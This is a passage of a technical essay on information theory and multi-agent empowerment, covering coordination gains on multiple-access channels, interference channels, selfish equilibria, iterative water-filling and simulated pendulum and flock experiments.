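If the actions match with probability ½ + d, the uncertainty falls by d bits, while the coordination requires about 2.9d² bits. Halving d halves the reduction in uncertainty but cuts the coordination required to a quarter. The survey compared the two only at the coordinated capacity, the last row of the table, so the effect looked tiny. Capdepuy and colleagues mention that other computations showed a stronger effect at rates below capacity.

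Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015) studied this effect in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation* by adding a "cooperation facilitator" to the multiple-access channel. The facilitator is a third party that learns something about both senders' messages before they transmit and sends each of them a short hint. Each sender has several codewords for each message and uses its hint to choose one. The facilitator looks for a pair of codewords with the desired correlation. In a long block, it can almost always find one if the hints total slightly more than I(A;B) bits per step.

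They proved that for any discrete channel on which correlated inputs do better than independent ones, the gain per bit of hint grows without bound as the hints shrink towards zero. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) extended the result to any number of senders, on the condition that the correlated distribution uses only combinations of inputs that the best independent distribution also uses. Without this condition, even slight correlation could require hint bits in proportion to its size. The adder is one of the paper's examples.

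Their proof generalises the accounting above by starting from the best independent distribution and mixing in a small share of a correlated one. At first, the information rises in proportion to that share, while the hint rate needed for the correlation has a slope of zero. They also considered the Gaussian channel, where the receiver gets the sum of two signals plus random noise. For small hints, the gain on this channel is at least proportional to the square root of the hint rate.

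*Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Capacity?* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2018) shows that the gain goes to zero as the hints do, provided the codes only have to be reliable on average over all messages. For these codes, the infinite slope therefore doesn't hide a sudden jump, where any hint at all would give a fixed gain. Such a jump can occur on some channels if the code has to be reliable for every message.

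The returns can also be large when the hint rate is not close to zero. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) describes a series of channels on which the benefit is almost exponential in the hint rate. Noorzad (2017), in *Network Effects in Small Networks*, explains how they work. Each sender picks one of 2ᵐ symbols, and a fixed table marks every pair as good or bad. The receiver sees a good pair exactly but gets only an error message for a bad one. Most pairs in any large block of the table are bad, so independent senders can send at most about 1.24m bits in total. But every short stretch of a row or column contains a good pair, so a facilitator can direct a sender to it with a short hint. This raises the total to nearly 2m bits, and the hint's length needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of m.

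These returns depend on a facilitator that knows something about both messages. Noorzad compares this with an older model in which the senders talk to each other directly before transmitting. In that model, the total rises by at most the number of bits they exchange. Two robots that tell each other part of their plans match the older model. To get the larger returns, they would need a third party that knows both plans and can work out how they fit together.

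### Can coordination more than double capacity?

The vote on the door has a capacity of half a bit without coordination, and agents that always vote alike get a full bit. This doubling appears to be the limit. Capdepuy conjectured in his thesis that coordination can at most double the capacity of any channel with two actions per agent and four results, but he couldn't prove it. The 2012 paper adds that searches with other numbers of actions and results found no exception either.

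There are exceptions once the agents have more actions. The following counterexample is a new calculation, not Capdepuy's. Two agents vote on which of n doors to open. If they agree, that door opens; otherwise, one of the n doors opens at random. With n = 2, this is the original vote.

Coordinated agents can vote together every time, choosing each of the n doors equally often. The open door then shows their choice without error, so the coordinated capacity is log₂ n bits, the maximum possible with n outcomes.

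Independent agents do much worse, because they rarely agree unless they stick to a few doors. Suppose an observer sees which door opened and is also told whether the votes matched. The extra fact can't reduce what the observer learns, so this gives an upper limit on the capacity. The limit has two parts:

- Whether the votes matched is a yes-or-no fact, so it gives at most 1 bit.
- If they didn't match, the open door says nothing more about the votes. If they did, it shows which door both agents chose. Let tᵢ be the probability that both vote for door i. The average information from this part is at most −Σ tᵢ log₂ tᵢ.

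Since the agents vote independently, tᵢ is the product of their separate probabilities of voting for door i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots sᵢ = √tᵢ add up to at most 1. The second part equals 2 Σ sᵢ · (sᵢ log₂ 1/sᵢ). The expression in brackets is never more than 0.531, so the second part is at most 1.07 bits. The uncoordinated capacity is therefore below 2.1 bits, however many doors there are.

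With 32 doors, the coordinated capacity is 5 bits, more than twice the 2.1-bit upper bound on the uncoordinated capacity. The gap is probably wider, since independent agents get only 1.33 bits by voting evenly for the same two doors. Three doors seem to be enough to break the factor-of-two rule. Coordinated agents then have 1.58 bits, while the best independent strategy appears to be the same two-door one, which gives about 0.69 bits. No other fixed factor would fix the rule, because the coordinated capacity, log₂ n for n doors, grows without limit while the uncoordinated capacity stays below 2.1 bits.

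A search could easily miss these channels. With three actions per agent and three results, there are a billion channels even if every probability is a multiple of one third. The conjecture in the thesis, for two actions and four results, remains open.

Capdepuy and colleagues had some reason to expect a factor of two, because a similar limit holds for feedback. Thomas (1987) proved in *Feedback can at most double Gaussian multiple access channel capacity* that letting the senders see past outputs increases the total capacity of a Gaussian channel by less than a factor of two. He also showed that feedback increases the total capacity of any channel with m senders by at most a factor of m, or two for a pair of agents. Kramer (2021) lowered the Gaussian limit to about 1.54 in *Feedback Gains for Gaussian Massive Multiple-Access Channels*.

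Feedback lets senders correlate their actions, but only by using earlier results, which came through the same channel. Coordinated capacity assumes that they can share any amount of information without using the channel. In the vote with 32 doors, they need 5 new shared bits at every step to choose the door.

### Whose control is it?

When the two voters always agree, each one's vote matches the door that opens, but neither can choose the door alone. If B's vote is fixed and A knows it, A can only open B's door or start the lottery. With 32 doors, that choice gives A about 0.9 bits of empowerment. Whatever tells both agents how to vote has the full 5 bits, because it can choose any of the 32 doors.

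Capdepuy and colleagues prove more generally that, after subtracting the information that comes from the agents' common source, coordination can't raise the total above the uncoordinated capacity. When touching agents coordinate, they can send 2.58 bits about their actions, but at most 2.5 of those bits can originate with the agents themselves. A shared clock or schedule can still change how the agents divide the total, as taking turns did on the staircase.

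The facilitator avoids this limit because the correlation it creates depends on the senders' own messages, so the extra bits carry those messages. This requires both agents to settle their plans in advance and reveal at least part of them. For agents that don't do this, coordinated capacity measures what the pair could do if a single controller ran both, which is too high an upper bound on the control that A and B can each have.

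## Two agents with separate sensors: the Gaussian interference channel

So far both agents have seen the same result, but most agents see only part of the world, and often only that part matters to them. Suppose A and B live in adjoining rooms. Each has a thermometer and a unit that can heat or cool the room, and some of the air from each unit leaks next door. A's empowerment depends on A's thermometer, not B's. The two rooms form an interference channel, with the leaking air as the interference.

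The shared-result model still gives an upper limit here. The sum of the two rates cannot exceed the information that the two readings together carry about both actions, an outer bound stated in *The Interference Channel with Entangled Transmitters* (Hawellek, Mohan and colleagues, 2024).

### Treating the neighbour as noise

Let A's unit change the temperature of A's room by X₁ degrees, and B's unit change B's room by X₂ degrees. Measured from what they would otherwise have been, the two temperatures are

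R₁ = X₁ + aX₂ + Z₁

R₂ = X₂ + aX₁ + Z₂

The cross-gain a is the strength of the leak. Z₁ and Z₂ are random draughts, each Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. Each agent has a power limit P, the maximum allowed average of its own squared temperature change. Without this limit the capacity would be infinite, because an agent could space its settings so widely that the draughts would almost never blur them. With P = 15, a typical change is about 4 degrees.

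If B's unit is off, A's capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P), which is 2 bits for P = 15. If B's unit is on, A's mutual information is the entropy of R₁ minus the entropy of the part of R₁ that A did not cause. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v). When both agents use Gaussian settings at full power, R₁ has a variance of P + a²P + 1, and the part that A did not cause has a variance of a²P + 1. Subtracting the two entropies gives

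I(X₁;R₁) = ½ log₂(1 + P/(1 + a²P)).

Engineers call this treating interference as noise. It is the unconditional influence described in earlier sections. When the neighbour chooses its settings this way, Gaussian settings are also A's best choice, so the formula also gives A's empowerment. This is 1.12 bits at a² = 0.2 but only 0.48 bits at a² = 1, where each unit affects both rooms equally.

A and B could take turns instead. If the limit applies to average power, an agent that rests half the time can use a power of 30 in its own turns, which gives it ½ · ½ log₂ 31 = 1.24 bits. This beats treating interference as noise once a² exceeds about 0.15. But an agent can only save power for its own turns if power is something like fuel or battery charge. If the limit applies to the unit's power at each moment, taking turns gives each agent 1 bit, half of the 2 bits it would get by acting alone all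 the time, and at a² = 0.2 both do better by acting at once.

### When stronger interference helps

The other signal has structure, so a receiver may do better by decoding it than by ignoring it. Suppose each receiver has both codebooks and decodes both messages. In the following table, both agents use P = 15 and get equal rates, in bits per use.

| a² | Treating interference as noise | Taking turns with saved power | Decoding both messages |
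|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In the last row, each agent has the same 2 bits as if the other did not exist. Aydano Carleial discovered this effect in 1975. A's receiver first decodes B's message, treating A's own signal as noise. B's signal arrives with power a²P against noise of total power 1 + P, so the receiver can decode it at any rate up to ½ log₂(1 + a²P/(1 + P)). This is at least B's full rate, ½ log₂(1 + P), whenever a² ≥ 1 + P. The receiver then subtracts B's signal, which leaves A's signal free of interference. Interference above this threshold, which is 16 here, is called very strong.

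Between a² = 1 and the threshold, interference is called strong. Farsani (2012), in *Fundamental Limits of Communications in Interference Networks*, credits Hiroshi Sato with showing that decoding both messages is the best strategy there too. Requiring both receivers to do this does not lower the achievable rates. Once A's receiver has decoded A's message and subtracted the signal, it has B's signal at least as clearly as B's own receiver does. It could then add back A's signal in the right proportion, plus a little noise, to imitate B's reading exactly, so it can decode whatever B's receiver can. The capacity region is therefore the overlap of the regions of two multiple-access channels, one for each receiver. TU Berlin's *Interference Channel*, an online course text, gives the limits, which in the symmetric case are ½ log₂(1 + P) for each user and ½ log₂(1 + P + a²P) for the sum.

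### Splitting the message

Weak interference, with a² below 1, is harder. The other signal is too faint for the receiver to decode fully but may be too loud to ignore. In 1981 Te Sun Han and Kingo Kobayashi proposed a scheme in which each sender makes part of its message easy for both receivers to decode. *Gaussian Interference Channel Capacity to Within One Bit* (Etkin, Tse and Wang, 2008) analysed a simple version. Its advantage appears at high power, so the example here uses P = 4,096 and a² = 1/16. These values suit two radio links better than two rooms.

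1. Each sender splits its message into a private part, for its own receiver, and a common part, for both. It splits its power too, giving the private part just enough to reach the other receiver at the level of the noise. Here that is 16 units, since 16/16 = 1. The common part gets the other 4,080.
2. Each sender encodes the two parts separately and transmits the sum of the two codewords.
3. Each receiver decodes both common parts, treating both private parts as noise. The other sender's common part is the harder one. It arrives with a power of 255 against a background of 18, made up of 1 from the noise, 1 from the other private part and 16 from the receiver's own sender. The common rate can therefore be ½ log₂(1 + 255/18) = 1.96 bits.
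4. Each receiver subtracts the common parts and decodes its own private part, which has a power of 16 against a background of 2. This adds ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits.

Each user gets about 3.55 bits in total, compared with 2.04 if all the interference were treated as noise and 3.25 if the users took turns. Raising the private power would help the sender's own link but disturb the other receiver, while lowering it would barely help the other receiver because that receiver's own noise would remain.

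The full Han-Kobayashi scheme allows any input distributions, any split, and time-sharing among splits. Hawellek and colleagues list the seven inequalities that describe its region for given distributions. Two of them limit one user's rate plus twice the other's, a kind of tradeoff that the multiple-access pentagon doesn't have.

Etkin and colleagues proved that the simple version is never more than one bit per user below capacity, whatever the powers and gains. Their signals are complex numbers, which have two real dimensions, so in the real-valued channel used here the gap is at most half a bit. That gap is small for a radio link with a capacity of 10 bits but large for the two rooms. At P = 15 and a² = 0.2, the simple version gives 1.09 bits, less than either ignoring the interference or taking turns. The best equal rate is at most half a bit above this, and taking turns already gives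 1.24 bits, so the theorem only narrows the best equal rate to between 1.24 and 1.59 bits.

At high power the half bit hardly matters, and the theorem shows how the best equal rate depends on the interference. Let α be the logarithm of the interference power a²P divided by the logarithm of the signal power P. Etkin and colleagues express the rate as a fraction of what a user would have alone:

| Interference level α | Fraction of the solo rate | What the receivers do |
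|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 1 − α | Treat interference as noise |
| ½ to ⅔ | α | Decode part of it |
| ⅔ to 1 | 1 − α/2 | Decode part of it |
| 1 to 2 | α/2 | Decode all of it |
| Above 2 | 1 | Decode all of it first |

The fraction falls to a half, rises to two thirds, falls to a half again and then rises to one. So even with the best possible coding, a stronger disturbance does not always mean a lower rate. A measure of how much agents limit each other would be wrong if it always grew with the size of the disturbance.

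### What is still unknown about the region

For decades no one knew whether Han and Kobayashi's scheme reached the whole capacity region. Nair, Xia and Yazdanpanah (2015), in *Sub-optimality of the Han–Kobayashi Achievable Region for Interference Channels*, proved that it does not for some discrete channels. They chose channels in which only one receiver suffers interference, and applied the scheme to two successive uses treated as one, which lets a sender correlate its two inputs. On some of these channels, even after they halved the rates to count per use, the scheme reached points outside the Han–Kobayashi region.

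The improvement has to come from how the senders encode, because Bandemer, El Gamal and Kim showed in *Optimal Achievable Rates for Interference Networks with Random Codes* (2012) that no decoder can do better with the usual random codebooks, layered as in Han and Kobayashi's scheme.

The region can be described exactly as a limit over longer and longer sequences. For any pair of reliable codes of length k, each receiver's k readings must carry nearly k times the rate in information about its own sender's sequence, even if one treats the other sender's code as a random disturbance. So, as on the multiple-access channel, treating interference as noise reaches the entire region if the agents can choose distributions over sequences of any length. But nobody can compute the limit, and Nair and colleagues call finding a computable description a fundamental open problem.

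In November 2026, Qu, Fan and colleagues wrote in *Local Stability of Treating Interference as Noise* that the capacity region was still not known in general, even for two users. For Gaussian channels, *On the Optimality of Gaussian Code-books for Signaling* (2025) argues that Gaussian codebooks are enough under weak interference. Cioffi (2026), in *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region*, derives a region for any number of users, but for a redefined channel. The signals a user sends must be independent from one symbol to the next, whereas the standard definition allows any code. A symbol may span any finite number of channel uses, so signals can be correlated within it, but the region then depends on the chosen length.

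Gaussian signals are the best choice for a single link, but at a given power they are also the most damaging noise for another user's Gaussian link. They are therefore not an obvious choice here, and a proof that they are optimal has to show that the benefit to the sender outweighs the harm to the neighbour.

More is known at the other extreme, where interference is very weak. Farsani reports that three groups independently found a threshold below which treating interference as noise gives the largest possible sum of rates on the Gaussian channel. In the symmetric case the condition is a(1 + a²P) ≤ ½, so with P = 15 it holds for a² up to about 0.064. Qu and colleagues proved a similar result for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs and any number of users. They assume that, without interference, every input on each user's link can produce every output, and different input distributions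 always give different output distributions. If the interference added to these links is small enough, no code can beat the best sum of rates achievable by treating it as noise, and they give explicit bounds on how small it must be. For example, the result covers two lamps whose wiring reverses one command in ten, provided each switch has only a slight enough effect on the other lamp.

### Which results carry over to control

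Treating interference as noise carries over to agents most easily, because it requires only that B behave regularly. A doesn't need to know B's code or have an agreement with B. For weakly coupled agents, the results just described also show that A and B would gain nothing in total from decoding each other, so the formula is more than a pessimistic estimate.

Carleial's result that very strong interference does no harm depends on how B chooses its settings. At a² = 16, B's unit typically changes the temperature of A's room by 15 degrees, and A's own unit changes it by 4. If B draws its settings freely from a Gaussian distribution, A's empowerment is 0.04 bits. The 2 bits in the table require B to choose long sequences of settings from a list that A's receiver has. Even then, the receiver can work out B's sequence only after the block ends, when the temperature has already changed. A person,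 animal or robot that a stronger agent pushes about has no such list, so very strong interference leaves it with little empowerment.

A can also regain influence without a codebook. Suppose B uses only two settings, full heating and full cooling, which change A's room by plus or minus 15.5 degrees. B's average power is the same as before, but A can now tell from the thermometer which setting B chose, because A's own unit and the draughts rarely change the temperature enough to obscure the difference. A only has to know that B has two settings, and its unconditional influence rises from 0.04 bits to almost exactly 2. The damage therefore depends on how predictable the stronger agent is as well as how strong it is, and a calculation that assumes Gaussian disturbances will miss this.

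Knowing B's action beforehand would also help A. Farsani describes dirty paper coding, a technique for a sender that knows all of the interference in advance. The sender has several codewords for each message and picks the one that best fits the interference. It can then send at the full interference-free rate, even if its receiver knows nothing about the interference. The single-step case is simpler. If A sees B's setting before acting and can account for it when reading the thermometer, A's empowerment is 2 bits whatever B does.

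But those 2 bits only let A choose among about four distinguishable temperatures, all close to the one B has set, which may not be comfortable. If A uses all its power to oppose B, it can cancel a quarter of each change, which reduces the typical swing from 15.5 degrees to 11.6. As in the corridor, capacity does not reflect which outcomes A can reach. So observing or predicting the stronger agent restores all of A's empowerment but only part of what most people would call control.

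Han and Kobayashi's split suggests how a strong agent could leave a weaker one some influence. The strong agent could make its large movements predictable, like the common part of a message, and keep its unpredictable movements small enough to disturb the other agent no more than ordinary noise does. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem, which concerns codes over long blocks. But limiting the unpredictable movements doesn't require a code, only an estimate of how much the strong agent's movements affect the other's sensor.

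### Which points would selfish users choose?

In *Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel*, Berry and Tse (2010) asked which points of the capacity region the users could still reach if they stopped cooperating and each cared only about its own rate. In their game, each user chooses its own code and decoder. Its payoff is the rate of its code if its receiver's error rate stays below a small threshold, and zero otherwise. The Nash equilibrium region is the set of rate pairs the users can reach when neither could gain more than a negligible amount by changing only its own code and decoder.

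Earlier games on this channel, such as the one behind iterative water-filling, allowed only Gaussian codebooks and receivers that treat interference as noise. Berry and Tse point out that an equilibrium under those rules may no longer be one if a user can switch to a more sophisticated code. They allow any strategy, including changing the block length.

They solved the game exactly for a simplified channel in which each signal is a string of bits, ordered from strongest to weakest. Noise deletes the weakest bits. The other user's signal arrives shifted down, and where two bits land on the same level, the receiver gets only their XOR. The equilibrium region is the part of the capacity region inside a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each user's rate. The lower limit is the number of levels at the user's receiver that the other's signal can't reach, since the user can always send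 on those. The upper limit accounts for interference from the other user sending on its own such levels.

In an example with three levels, the other user's signal arrives shifted down by one level, so each receiver's top level is free of interference and the other user's first two bits land on its second and third levels. The capacity region includes the pair (3, 0), in which one user stays silent, but a selfish user would not accept a rate of 0 when it could get 1. In this example, the box runs from 1 to 2 bits for each user and lies entirely inside the capacity region, so every rate pair in the box is an equilibrium.

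At (2, 2), both users send on their first and third levels and leave the second empty. Each user's first bit lands on the other's empty second level, and its third bit is too weak to reach the other receiver. No bits collide, and the total of 4 bits is the most that any scheme can achieve. Berry and Tse found that some equilibrium on their simplified channel always reaches the largest possible sum, and that if the channel is symmetric, the best equal split is always an equilibrium. For the Gaussian channel, they determined the equilibrium region to within one bit. Quintero, Perlaza and colleagues (2017), in *Nash Region of the Linear Deterministic Interference Channel with Noisy Output Feedback*, extended the exact result for the simplified channel to senders that get noisy copies of their receivers' signals.

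This is more hopeful than Capdepuy's two-state world, where the equilibrium he found left both agents with less than half the empowerment they could have had. But (1, 1) is also an equilibrium. In it, both users fill all three levels with unpredictable bits, so only the top level gets through, and neither user can do better by changing strategy alone. Berry and Tse also assume that the players know the channel and each other's strategies, which is much more than two agents sharing a world would normally know.

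The good equilibrium is also fragile. At (2, 2), a selfish user neither gains nor loses by sending random bits on its second level, because at its own receiver that level already carries the other user's bit. But the random bits land on the other receiver's third level and halve the other user's rate. If both users do this, they end up at (1, 1), and neither can return to (2, 2) alone.

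## Linked pendulums and a flock: empowerment with interference treated as noise

In the two adjoining rooms, one formula gave each agent's empowerment because each agent made a single adjustment and the leak had a fixed strength. A robot takes many small actions, and their effect depends on where it and its neighbours are at the time. Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin extend the same approach to such systems in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They model a group of agents as an interference channel in which each agent treats the others' actions as noise, and they recompute every agent's empowerment at each moment. They tried the method on two linked pendulums and a simulated flock.

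### The method step by step

Each agent has a state, such as an angle and a speed, and a sensor that reads part of it. It also has a power budget, which limits the total variance of its actions over a planning period. The calculation has six steps:

1. Simulate the system from its current state as if nobody acted. Then work out how far a small change in each action would shift each agent's state at the end of the period. This replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation around the zero-action path.
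2. Arrange these sensitivities in a matrix and split it into blocks. The block F(A,A) holds A's effect on its own final state, and F(A,B) holds B's effect on A's.
3. Add up the noise at A's sensor. It consists of the sensor's own noise and the spread that the other agents' actions cause there through blocks such as F(A,B).
4. Find the distribution of A's action sequences that sends the most information through this noise. The best distribution is again Gaussian, and a procedure called water-filling finds it.
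5. Do the same for every agent in turn, always using the latest distributions of the others, and keep going round until the distributions stop changing. The agents are then at a Nash equilibrium, and each one's mutual information there counts as its empowerment.
6. Choose the real actions. An egoistic agent picks the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest. An altruistic agent does the same for the empowerment of another agent. Both assume that everyone else does nothing in the meantime.

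Once all the agents have acted, the calculation starts again from the new state. As with a single agent, the distributions in steps 4 and 5 are used only to score a state, and the agents never draw their actions from them.

### One round of water-filling

A channel with several actions and several readings splits into separate modes, each a pattern of actions that moves its own pattern of readings. The agent divides its power among the modes as water fills a vessel whose floor is higher where a mode is noisier, so quieter modes get more power and very noisy ones may get none.

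Suppose the units in the two rooms can change both temperature and humidity. Each agent has a power budget of 4 to divide between these two modes. The noise has a variance of 1 for temperature and 3 for humidity, and each change reaches the other room with half its power. At first neither unit is on. A pours in its power up to a level of 4, which puts 3 units into temperature and 1 into humidity. For B, the noise in temperature is now 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the noise in humidity is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. B's water level is 5, so B uses 2.5 units and 1.5 units. That completes the first round, and A then has to adjust to B:

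| Update | Noise in temperature | Noise in humidity | Power in temperature | Power in humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first round | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B, first round | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A, second round | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| B, second round | 2.375 | 3.625 | 2.625 | 1.375 |

Each update halves the distance to the equilibrium, where both agents put 2.67 units of power into temperature and 1.33 into humidity, and each has 0.77 bits of empowerment. If they agreed that one would change only the temperature and the other only the humidity, swapping roles every turn, each would average 0.89 bits. But this agreement is not an equilibrium, because the agent assigned to humidity would gain by using some of its power on temperature.

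### Why selfish updates work on one channel and not on the other

Water-filling in turns works much more reliably on the multiple-access channel, where all senders share one receiver. In *Iterative Water-filling for Gaussian Vector Multiple Access Channels* (2004), Yu, Rhee and colleagues proved that it reaches the largest possible total rate there from any starting point. As in the two rooms, A's rate is the entropy of the reading minus the entropy of the part that A did not cause, and A's choice affects only the first term. The total rate contains the same term, so whenever an agent raises its own rate, the total rises by the same amount. After one round, the total falls short of the maximum by at most half a nat (0.72 bits) per user per output dimension. The receiver still has to decode the senders one after another to achieve this total. The procedure also finds only the largest total,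 not the rest of the capacity region.

On an interference channel, A's choice also changes what B's receiver reads, and B may lose more than A gains. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, show how this can become a prisoner's dilemma. Two users share two equally noisy frequency bands. Each can keep to a band of its own or spread its power over both by water-filling. With a power of 15, a noise level of 1 and half the power leaking across, their formulas give user A these rates in bits:

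| | B keeps to its own band | B water-fills |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its own band | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| A water-fills | 2.07 | 1.37 |

Each user gets more by water-filling, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1.37 bits each, although both would get 2 bits if they kept to their own bands. If the leak is weak enough, the dilemma disappears because spreading is better for both than keeping to separate bands. If the leak is strong enough, each user does best to keep to its own band when the other spreads. Berry and Tse's game has better equilibria because its users can choose any code and decoder, whereas here users may not decode the interference.

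There can also be several equilibria. Suppose each change in one room reached the other with twice its power instead of half. If A goes first, the updates end with A using only temperature, for 1.16 bits, and B using only humidity, for 0.61. If B goes first, the roles are swapped. In a third equilibrium, both agents use both modes and have 0.42 bits each. The agents' numbering could decide which one scores higher in a case like this, since Shah and colleagues update them in a fixed numerical order.

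### When the updates settle

In the example, each update halved the error because half the power leaked across. With twice the power leaking across, each update doubles the error until one agent has dropped a mode entirely. If the two agents start with an even split and update at the same moment, they never settle and end up jumping together back and forth between temperature and humidity.

*Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025), which Shah and colleagues cite on this point, gives the general condition for convergence. Each round of updates must be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of power allocations to at most β times what it was, for some fixed β below 1. There is then exactly one equilibrium, and the updates converge to it from any starting point, with an error that shrinks at least as fast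 as βᵗ over t rounds. This holds whether the agents update in turn, all at once or at irregular times with outdated information. If the interference is near the limit, agents can damp the oscillations by moving only part of the way to their best response.

Engineers check for a contraction by collecting the cross-effects in a matrix and calculating its spectral radius, the factor by which the matrix multiplies a disturbance in the long run. The spectral radius must be below 1. Wang's sample matrix for a single band always passes because the entries in each row add up to less than 1. This is harmless with one band, where a user has nothing to divide, but such a matrix wouldn't detect a problem with several bands.

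Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008), in *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm*, prove that an equilibrium always exists and give a test for whether it is unique and the updates converge. This test suits the pendulums and the flock better because it covers channels with many inputs and outputs. It uses a matrix that contains, for each pair of agents, the largest ratio of the power that one agent's actions produce at the other's sensor to the power that the other's own actions produce there. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1, the equilibrium is unique and the updates converge. With two agents, the product of the two ratios must be below 1, so a strong agent may disturb a weak one a great deal if the weak one hardly disturbs it in return. With more agents, it is enough that the ratios at each sensor add up to less than 1. This form of the test applies if each agent has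 at least as many independent actions as readings, as it normally does when it plans a long sequence. Otherwise, the condition is stricter and also depends on the noise and the power budgets.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an iteration that violates them may still converge. A unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee convergence either. In an example from Leshem and Zehavi, three users form a ring, and each user's signal reaches the next user's receiver at twice the power of the signal meant for that receiver. In the only equilibrium, every user puts two thirds of its power into the quieter band. The updates never reach this equilibrium, whether the users take turns or update simultaneously.

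None of this trouble can occur in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, because every sensor there reads a single angle. With one reading there is only one mode. Each agent puts its whole budget into the pattern of actions that moves its own angle most, and this is the best pattern however much noise the others make. The distributions are final after one round, and the equilibrium is unique even if the interference is very strong. For two agents, A's empowerment in bits is then

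½ log₂(1 + P_A·f² / (σ² + P_B·g²)),

where P_A and P_B are the budgets, σ² is the sensor noise, f is the strength of A's effect on its own angle, and g is how strongly B's chosen pattern moves A's angle. This is the formula for the two rooms again, except that f and g change as the agents move.

### Two linked pendulums

In the first experiment, two pendulums hang side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent applies a torque to its own hinge and senses its own angle. It plans 1.3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds, so an action sequence is 130 torques.

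A pendulum has the most empowerment when upright, because it is unstable there and a slight push grows into a large movement. In the linear approximation for a weight on a light one-metre rod, the same power produces about 240 times as much variance in the final angle after 1.3 seconds near the upright position as near the hanging one. If the sensor noise is low, this adds about 4 bits of empowerment. An egoistic agent therefore tries to swing up and stay there without being given that goal.

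Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of both agents and recorded which pendulums ended within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical, a generous definition of upright. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to reach the top and hold the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated the other. Neither pendulum got upright when the torque was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

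When the right-hand agent was made altruistic, so that it acted to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum got up over a much larger range of torques than when both agents were egoistic. More torque for the right-hand agent widened that range further. The pendulums and the tendon were the same as before, so strength that had kept the weaker agent down now helped it up. How one agent's power affects another therefore depends on what the first agent uses it for as well as on the coupling between them.

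Step 3 counts the right-hand agent's actions as random disturbance at full power, even when that agent is an altruist. The calculation therefore leaves out any help the agent could give by being predictable, and includes only the help it gives by moving the left pendulum into a better position. In the two rooms, a neighbour that kept to two known settings restored nearly all of A's empowerment.

### A flock that refuses to align

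The second experiment uses a version of the Vicsek model, a standard physics simulation in which particles move at constant speed and turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Physicists measure how well the headings align with an order parameter, the length of the average of all the agents' direction arrows. It is 1 if all the agents are heading the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. Shah and colleagues simulated 125 agents in a square whose opposite edges join up. Each agent could sense its own heading and control its angular acceleration, in addition to the usual pull from its neighbours.

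Without this extra control, the flock soon aligned and the order parameter approached 1. The agents' average empowerment fell steadily, since an agent in an aligned flock can't turn away for long before its neighbours pull it back. With egoistic control, the order parameter stayed near 0 and the average empowerment stayed much higher. The flock still developed structure. Snapshots on the project page show random headings after 1 second, then thin filaments, and finally two streams moving in opposite directions at 200 seconds.

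The model's alignment rule may explain why opposite headings are attractive. In many versions of the model, the neighbours' pull is proportional to the sine of the angle between their heading and the agent's. If the agent is heading the same way as its neighbours, the pull cancels any small turn. If it is heading exactly opposite, the pull is also zero, but any small turn grows, as a small tilt does in an upright pendulum. In the two streams, this can happen only where they meet, because agents deep inside a stream have neighbours going the same way.

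A second simulation, in which 99 agents acted to raise the empowerment of one egoistic leader, fits this explanation even better. The 99 aligned with one another while the leader moved in the opposite direction, and the leader's empowerment rose. The others gave up their freedom to turn, so the leader gained at their expense. In the egoistic flock, by contrast, average empowerment was higher than without control, so the agents were not simply dividing a fixed total.

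Agents in the flock directly affect one another only at close range. Shah and colleagues measured the average size of the cross-effect blocks, such as F(A,B), in three random states. It was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for pairs less than 1.76 length units apart and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for pairs up to twice that distance. For pairs more than 5.28 units apart, it was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The number of operations needed to add up all the interference grows with the square of the number of agents. If each agent can ignore all but its nearest neighbours, the method remains practical for large groups.

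### Simulated groups that behave differently

Other agents that keep their options open do align. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated 50 agents that moved on an open plane and saw one another through a ring of 40 light sensors. At each step, an agent could go straight on at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. It looked four steps ahead, counted the different views each choice could lead to, and took the choice with the most. Views after a predicted collision didn't count.

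The agents formed tight swarms with an order parameter of about 0.98, although they had no rule for aligning or staying together. Charlesworth and Turner explain that the count depends only on what an agent could see later, not on how varied the swarm is now. An agent in a compact, aligned swarm can reach the greatest variety of views by changing its position relative to its neighbours. If the agents started too far apart or with headings that were too mixed, they split into smaller groups.

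Shah and colleagues point to the choice of sensor as a reason for the contrast with their own flock. That is plausible, because an agent that sees only others senses nothing when it is alone, while an agent that senses its own heading still can. But the two simulations also differ in other ways. Charlesworth and Turner's agents are not drawn towards their neighbours' heading, so aligning doesn't reduce their control. They also assume that the others will keep going straight at constant speed, which is nearly true in an aligned swarm, whereas the 2026 method treats the others as noise even when they are easy to predict. Charlesworth and Turner also tried two more complex assumptions about the others' movements, and in both cases found a degree of order at which the predicted and actual alignment agreed.

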